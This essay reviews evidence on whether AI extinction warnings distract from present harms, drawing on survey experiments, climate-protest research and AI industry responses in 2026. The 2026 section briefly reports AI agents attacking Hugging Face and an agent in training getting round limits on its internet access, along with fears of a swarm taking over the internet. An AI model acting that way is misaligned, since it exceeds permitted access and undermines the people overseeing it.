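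Before ChatGPT was released, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence could distract people from pressing current issues.

Other critics worry about problems outside AI. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote in the magazine Noema in July 2023 that treating AI extinction as a worldwide priority would probably draw attention away from "more pressing matters outside of AI", and they listed climate change first. Some of the public agree. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26 per cent of Americans rejected the extinction statement. Of those, 36 per cent (about one American in eleven) said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change.

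A distraction gets more attention than it deserves, so whether extinction warnings are a distraction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Few people would say they distract from deepfakes if the chance were 10 per cent, but if it were one in a billion, even an hour of a minister's time might be too much. Critics and defenders of the warnings often argue about distraction when they actually disagree about the risk. Researchers can still test whether attention to extinction reduces attention to other problems without settling how dangerous AI is.

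### Taking the argument apart

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that, if it does, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

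| Supposed effect | Their answer |
| --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves | Executives already had that influence, and many academics and others signed the extinction statement too |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little sign of it, and companies still respond to present scandals, as Google did when its image generator gave biased results |
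| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also deny that these effects would amount to a distraction, arguing that attention isn't always fixed and that money raised by hype could pay for work on present as well as future harms. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

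Their criticism of the investment claim is persuasive, because ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement. They are less convincing about companies, since an executive can apologise for a biased image generator and still talk to senators about superintelligence. They also set out the argument in a way that makes it harder to defend than necessary, because a critic doesn't need to show all four effects. The charge would be true even if extinction talk led only politicians to neglect present harms.

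Another weakness of the examples from politics is that they don't show what would have happened without the warnings. A governor who signs a bill on deepfakes hasn't forgotten present harms, but he might have signed more such bills if nobody had been talking about extinction. To find out, we would need to compare people or governments that heard the warnings with similar ones that didn't. Researchers have done this for individuals.

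### What happened to concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, using samples balanced for ideology and gender. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
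- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines, each with a line or two of text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its present dangers, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject rather than tone.

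Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who saw the existential headlines with people who saw none. Present harms here include bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
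| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. When they run many tests, some will pass by luck, so they adjust the p-values upwards. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four would be expected to pass even if all 69 were false.

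The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Distraction should have lowered the ratings for present harms, but six of the seven changes in those ratings were increases, only one of them statistically significant.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the threshold. A critic could fairly cite it as a sign of distraction. But Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

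Participants also started out more worried about present harms. They rated existential harm as less likely, and even those who had just read about extinction were still more worried about present harms. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) found something similar among 400 American voters and 120 AI experts. Both groups thought existential outcomes were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened.

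*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on these experiments, goes too far in saying that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Participants read five headlines once, in 2024, and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines. Rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk. Someone can rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, then sign a petition about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi included a ranking of risks earlier in the project, but their main conclusion rests on the ratings.

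The researchers describe their findings more cautiously. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Climate researchers have argued about distraction for much longer. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. In work she drew on, Argentine farmers became less concerned about the climate as they grew more concerned about political risks, although the climate risk had not changed. If she was right, people who become more afraid of AI should worry less about climate change.

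The Covid-19 pandemic suddenly gave almost everyone something new to fear, so it was a severe test of whether a new threat reduces concern about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19.

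Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) studied worry and attention separately, using surveys in the United States, Italy and China as well as Twitter posts. People who became more worried about the pandemic did not become less worried about the climate, and if anything the two worries rose together. But attention did behave like a finite pool, as people talked less about climate change when they talked more about Covid-19.

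These studies suggest that fear of AI is unlikely to reduce people's fear of global warming. They aren't a direct test, because they concern a pandemic rather than AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important people thought other social problems were, but their article doesn't discuss the answers. Concern about AI and concern for the environment can also reinforce each other, as opposition to data centres suggests.

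The result for attention makes the distraction charge harder to dismiss. People can stay just as worried about the climate while hearing and talking about it less, and politicians may respond to what people talk about.

### Time in parliaments and newsrooms

Extinction warnings can take attention from other problems even if no voter's opinion changes, because legislatures have limited sitting days and newspapers have limited front-page space. An hour-long hearing on extinction, for example, uses an hour that senators could have used to discuss fraud. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also separate these effects in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They note that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

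Evidence at this level is mostly from 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But introducing a bill takes much less time than passing one, so the bills are weak evidence of where Congress spent its effort.

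Critics have a better example in Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues consider this focus natural, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. This is a good answer to the critics only if the other bodies do address present harms.

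Swoboda and colleagues rely on data about funding and public interest that Grunewald collected in 2023. Searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after extinction warnings made headlines that spring. Foundations continued to fund groups that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Interest in AI of every kind was growing at the time, so these figures can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. When Grunewald tried to allow for that growth, he found that interest in extinction was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright but had no clear effect on searches about most other subjects.

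Extinction warnings may not have drawn enough public attention to distract much from other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of a present harm therefore prompted more searches about regulation than the extinction warnings did. These figures all predate September 2026, when extinction was in the news for weeks. Searches from that month would be a much better test.

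Spending on AI risk diverts little money, if any, from climate change. When 80,000 Hours compared the two, climate philanthropy was at least a hundred times larger than spending on AI risk, so even if every dollar for AI risk had come from climate budgets, they would have shrunk by about 1 per cent at most. The effect on attention is harder to measure. A newspaper may move its climate reporter to AI because of share prices, jobs or chatbots in schools rather than extinction warnings. Researchers could count climate stories and hearings in the weeks after a burst of extinction warnings and compare the totals with those from weeks when AI was in the news for other reasons.

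How much the two concerns compete also depends on which measures people ask for. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing that harm would serve both causes. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could help catch both a biased hiring system and an AI agent that attacks another company. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. A regulator with ten engineers would have to decide how many to assign to each problem.

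## Have existential warnings led to practical action?

Existential warnings have led to some practical action, though less than campaigners wanted. Climate protesters probably raised public concern and won Germany's Green party some votes, but there is little evidence that declaring an emergency cuts emissions. Warnings about AI helped bring about a summit, testing institutes, research money and state laws. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown only in 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations.

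It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. A council that declares a climate emergency and then insulates its schools may already have planned to insulate them.

### Declaring an emergency

More than 69 per cent of local authorities in the UK have declared a climate emergency, according to IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action*. A declaration gives a council no new money or powers, and councils have no clear legal duty to tackle climate change. An environmental law charity that looked at what councils did next found many good projects but concluded that often "the action does not match the rhetoric" (Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*). Many councils had set targets for cutting emissions without milestones or any way to monitor progress.

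The Climate Mobilization, which campaigns for climate emergency declarations, is more hopeful. It reports that places that declared an emergency brought their net-zero dates forward from 2050 to 2040, 2035 or earlier. But an earlier date is only a promise, and the declarations may not have caused the change, since councils that care about the climate are more likely both to declare an emergency and to set an early date.

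By the end of 2022, 39 of the 79 councils in the Australian state of Victoria had declared a climate emergency, and 38 of those 39 belonged to regional climate alliances, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. If the councils that declared cut emissions faster than the other 40, the alliances could be the reason. A fairer test would compare alliance members that declared with alliance members that didn't, using their records from before and after the declarations.

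Neither Britain's national emergency declaration nor Extinction Rebellion's protests started the process that led to the country's net zero law, though the protests may have helped the law through Parliament quickly. Ministers asked their official climate advisers for a new target in October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and the advisers published their recommendation the next day, so they must have written it before the vote. Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal target that June.

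*What next for local government climate emergency declarations*, based on interviews in London, describes declarations as statements of intent, political gestures and ways to stimulate local action. It argues that they make emissions look like a local responsibility, which discourages people from asking how much a council can do about a global danger. Some critics feared that governments would use an emergency to restrict people's freedom, but researchers quoted in the University of Sheffield's *Climate emergencies* had not seen this happen.

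### What the protests changed

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London for ten days. The share of Britons who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17 per cent before the protests to 29 per cent immediately afterwards, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in this result. Climate change was also in the news because David Attenborough's BBC documentary on it went out that same week and Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament a few days later.

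In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (2024), Ben Kenward and Cameron Brick surveyed the same 832 people before, during and after the protests. They too found a rise in environmental concern, but the survey couldn't separate the effect of the protests from that of the documentary. So they also ran an experiment with another 1,441 people, some of whom were shown media reports about the protests. Reports from activist media made people more dissatisfied with the government. They also found that the public became slightly more polarised about activism itself, although overall support for it didn't fall.

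The best evidence on votes comes from Germany. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) uses mobile-phone data and records of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people from each county joined the school strikes. The Greens' vote share rose about 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher.

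Counties with more environmentally minded residents might have both more strikers and more Green voters, so the researchers also used the weather. Rain on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, kept some people at home and seems to have reduced later participation too. Since rain doesn't depend on a county's politics, counties where it rained can serve as a rough comparison group. This method gave a gain of 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.85. A simpler version of the calculation gave a larger gain, but it could easily have been due to chance.

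The ifo Institute, where several of the researchers work, attributes 0.45 points of the Greens' 6.3-point gain, or about 7 per cent, to the protests. By that estimate, the Greens would have done nearly as well without the protests.

Fabel and colleagues found the link between protests and voting only among parents of children under 18. Teenagers who join strikes may persuade their parents at home more effectively than slogans do. Local newspapers also published about 9 per cent more climate coverage where participation was higher.

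Some strikers got a more concrete result by going to court. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled for young activists who had challenged the country's climate law, and the government then brought its net-zero date forward from 2050 to 2045. The activists successfully argued that the law threatened their future freedoms by leaving too much of the emissions reduction to later years, and they didn't have to show that humanity would go extinct.

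In *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, Brehm and Gruhl (2024) studied German climate protests in general and found that concern was 1.2 percentage points higher in the days after a protest than in the days before. No group became significantly less concerned. Peaceful marches and civil disobedience had similar effects, according to Hertie School's *Climate protests increase concern about climate change in Germany*.

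*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025), a study of the German road-blocking group Last Generation, gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons. Support for the Greens rose a day or two *before* the blockades, which the group rarely announced in advance. Climate news had probably influenced both the public and the protesters. Streyczek found no clear effect of the blockades themselves, but he could use only 29 of them, and his estimate is compatible with anything from a 5-point fall in Green support to a 7-point rise.

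The evidence on activism more broadly is mixed. A Yale review of 50 articles, summarised in a post by relianceschool, found strong evidence that climate activism affects public opinion, moderate evidence that it affects votes, and a need for more research on whether it changes policy. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 American movements from 2017 to 2022. According to Streyczek, it found that most major protests failed to shift opinion.

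None of these studies isolates the effect of the existential message. People who sat in the road in London were warning of extinction, but any effect they had could also have come from the disruption.

### Can an extreme group help a moderate one?

Campaigners often defend unpopular protests by citing the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group changes support for a moderate group with similar aims. Support can rise if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or fall if the public blames the whole movement.

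In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. Those who read about radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderates more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. Campaigners who only issue more frightening warnings than a moderate group such as Friends of the Earth may therefore not increase support for it.

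Researchers at Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory in November 2022, when the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more likely to support and identify with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Sam Nadel, the lab's director, says in The Guardian's *What next for climate activism* that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. The study can't show that awareness caused the support, because everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, which left no comparison group. Someone who started following climate news that week could easily have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

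The German public broadly rejected the blockades, but Clean Energy Wire reports that several cities considered or negotiated deals with Last Generation to make climate commitments if the group stopped blocking their roads. Those cities were responding to traffic jams, and a group with any other demand could have used the same method.

### A climate law named after inflation

The Inflation Reduction Act, passed in August 2022, was the largest climate law in American history. It set aside about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for things like solar farms, batteries and electric cars. Democrats promoted it as a way to lower energy bills, create factory jobs and make the country less dependent on foreign energy. Joe Manchin, who represented the coal state of West Virginia, held the deciding vote in the Senate. He had rejected an earlier, broader bill, and he defended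 this one as a way to fight inflation and strengthen energy security.

Democrats had made climate a priority before they had a bill to promote, so this is a less clear win for practical messages over existential ones than it looks. Young activists had campaigned on the climate emergency since 2018, and Joe Biden had called climate change an existential threat when he ran for president. Without these warnings, Democrats might have spent the money on something else. Alarm plausibly put climate on the agenda, and arguments about jobs and prices plausibly won the last vote.

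The practical case did not win over Republicans either. None in Congress voted for the law, and in 2025 they ended many of its tax credits early, although much of the investment had gone to districts they represented.

### AI warnings before there were incidents

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started an AI company that year.

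Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the systems of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He has a point about the research, but the letter also called for companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and that work didn't have to wait for better systems. In 2026, Amodei himself proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

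The extinction statement of May 2023 was followed by more practical action. About a week later, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November. There, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, and the United States announced one of its own. In April, Sunak's government had already promised £100 million for a group to study such models, so it would have done something without the statement. But no AI system had yet caused a disaster, so a summit devoted mainly to catastrophic risk probably wouldn't have happened if people hadn't warned of one.

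The same is true of a law that California passed in September 2025. It makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an outside audit. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Both laws came before the incidents of 2026.

Funding rose after the warnings too. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*. The increase also came before the incidents, though faster AI progress may have persuaded funders as much as the warnings did.

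### What made companies slow down in 2026?

The table gives the reasons that company leaders or their companies offered at the time.

| 2026 | Action | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Amodei asks for compulsory testing of advanced AI | AI is advancing much faster than legislation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | AI is speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
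| Late September | OpenAI pauses most training and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got round limits on its internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

The June entry comes from Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

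OpenAI's pause is the clearest response to an incident. Amodei's September essay is harder to classify. He admits that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Earlier warnings probably helped make the attack alarming, since someone who had never heard the argument about loss of control might have treated it as an ordinary security failure.

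The essay may have given other companies an occasion to support a slowdown they were already considering, more than it persuaded them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, but said that slowing down had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Employees were also pressing for it, and Amodei's essay links to the website of a campaign called Pacing the Frontier.

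Politicians also began to cite the industry's fears. Senator Chris Van Hollen, calling for AI development to be slowed, said that "the people building this technology are concerned about the loss of human control". A poll reported by Common Dreams found that 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause work on more advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

Donald Trump called the alarm a hoax on 14 September. Two weeks later, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls and outside auditors. Since Trump had just rejected the warning, he was more likely responding to worried voters, or to companies that preferred a voluntary accord to a law, than to the warning itself.

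### Since October

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and wants Congress to require testing, audits and limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and over 100 more employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

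Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. In its October prospectus for a stock-market listing, the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", which it said was to protect against theft. It also released new models on 9 November. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay is probably real.

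Whether or not the delay is real, it is small. METR, the independent testing group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the company lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still improve them about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier. It will lose less than six weeks of progress because smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

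### Do people who expect doom give up?

In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed. But surveys suggest that worried people mostly do more about climate change. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied 12,246 people in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety were more likely to act in environmentally friendly ways in 24 of the countries, and to take part in activism in 12. The researchers couldn't tell whether anxiety led to action or the other way round.

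*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues, used surveys of Americans to distinguish expecting failure from believing that nothing can be done. People who doubted that humanity would do enough were more likely to support climate policy and take political action. People who thought the problem was beyond human control, or who trusted God or nature to solve it, were less likely to do either. This may help explain why the doom message in the 63-country experiment reduced tree planting.

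Fear of catastrophe can also affect people's personal decisions. Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod (1993) found that Americans who had become less afraid of nuclear war tended to save more, which would make sense if they thought they were more likely to live to retirement. There is no comparable evidence on fear of AI.

Some of the most influential people in AI responded to their fears about it by building it. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Amodei worked on AI risks from 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic because he believed a careful company could influence the others to be safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that this also draws the others into a race towards superintelligence. Google would have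 kept building AI anyway, but two of its strongest competitors exist partly because their founders took the warnings seriously and thought AI development couldn't be stopped.
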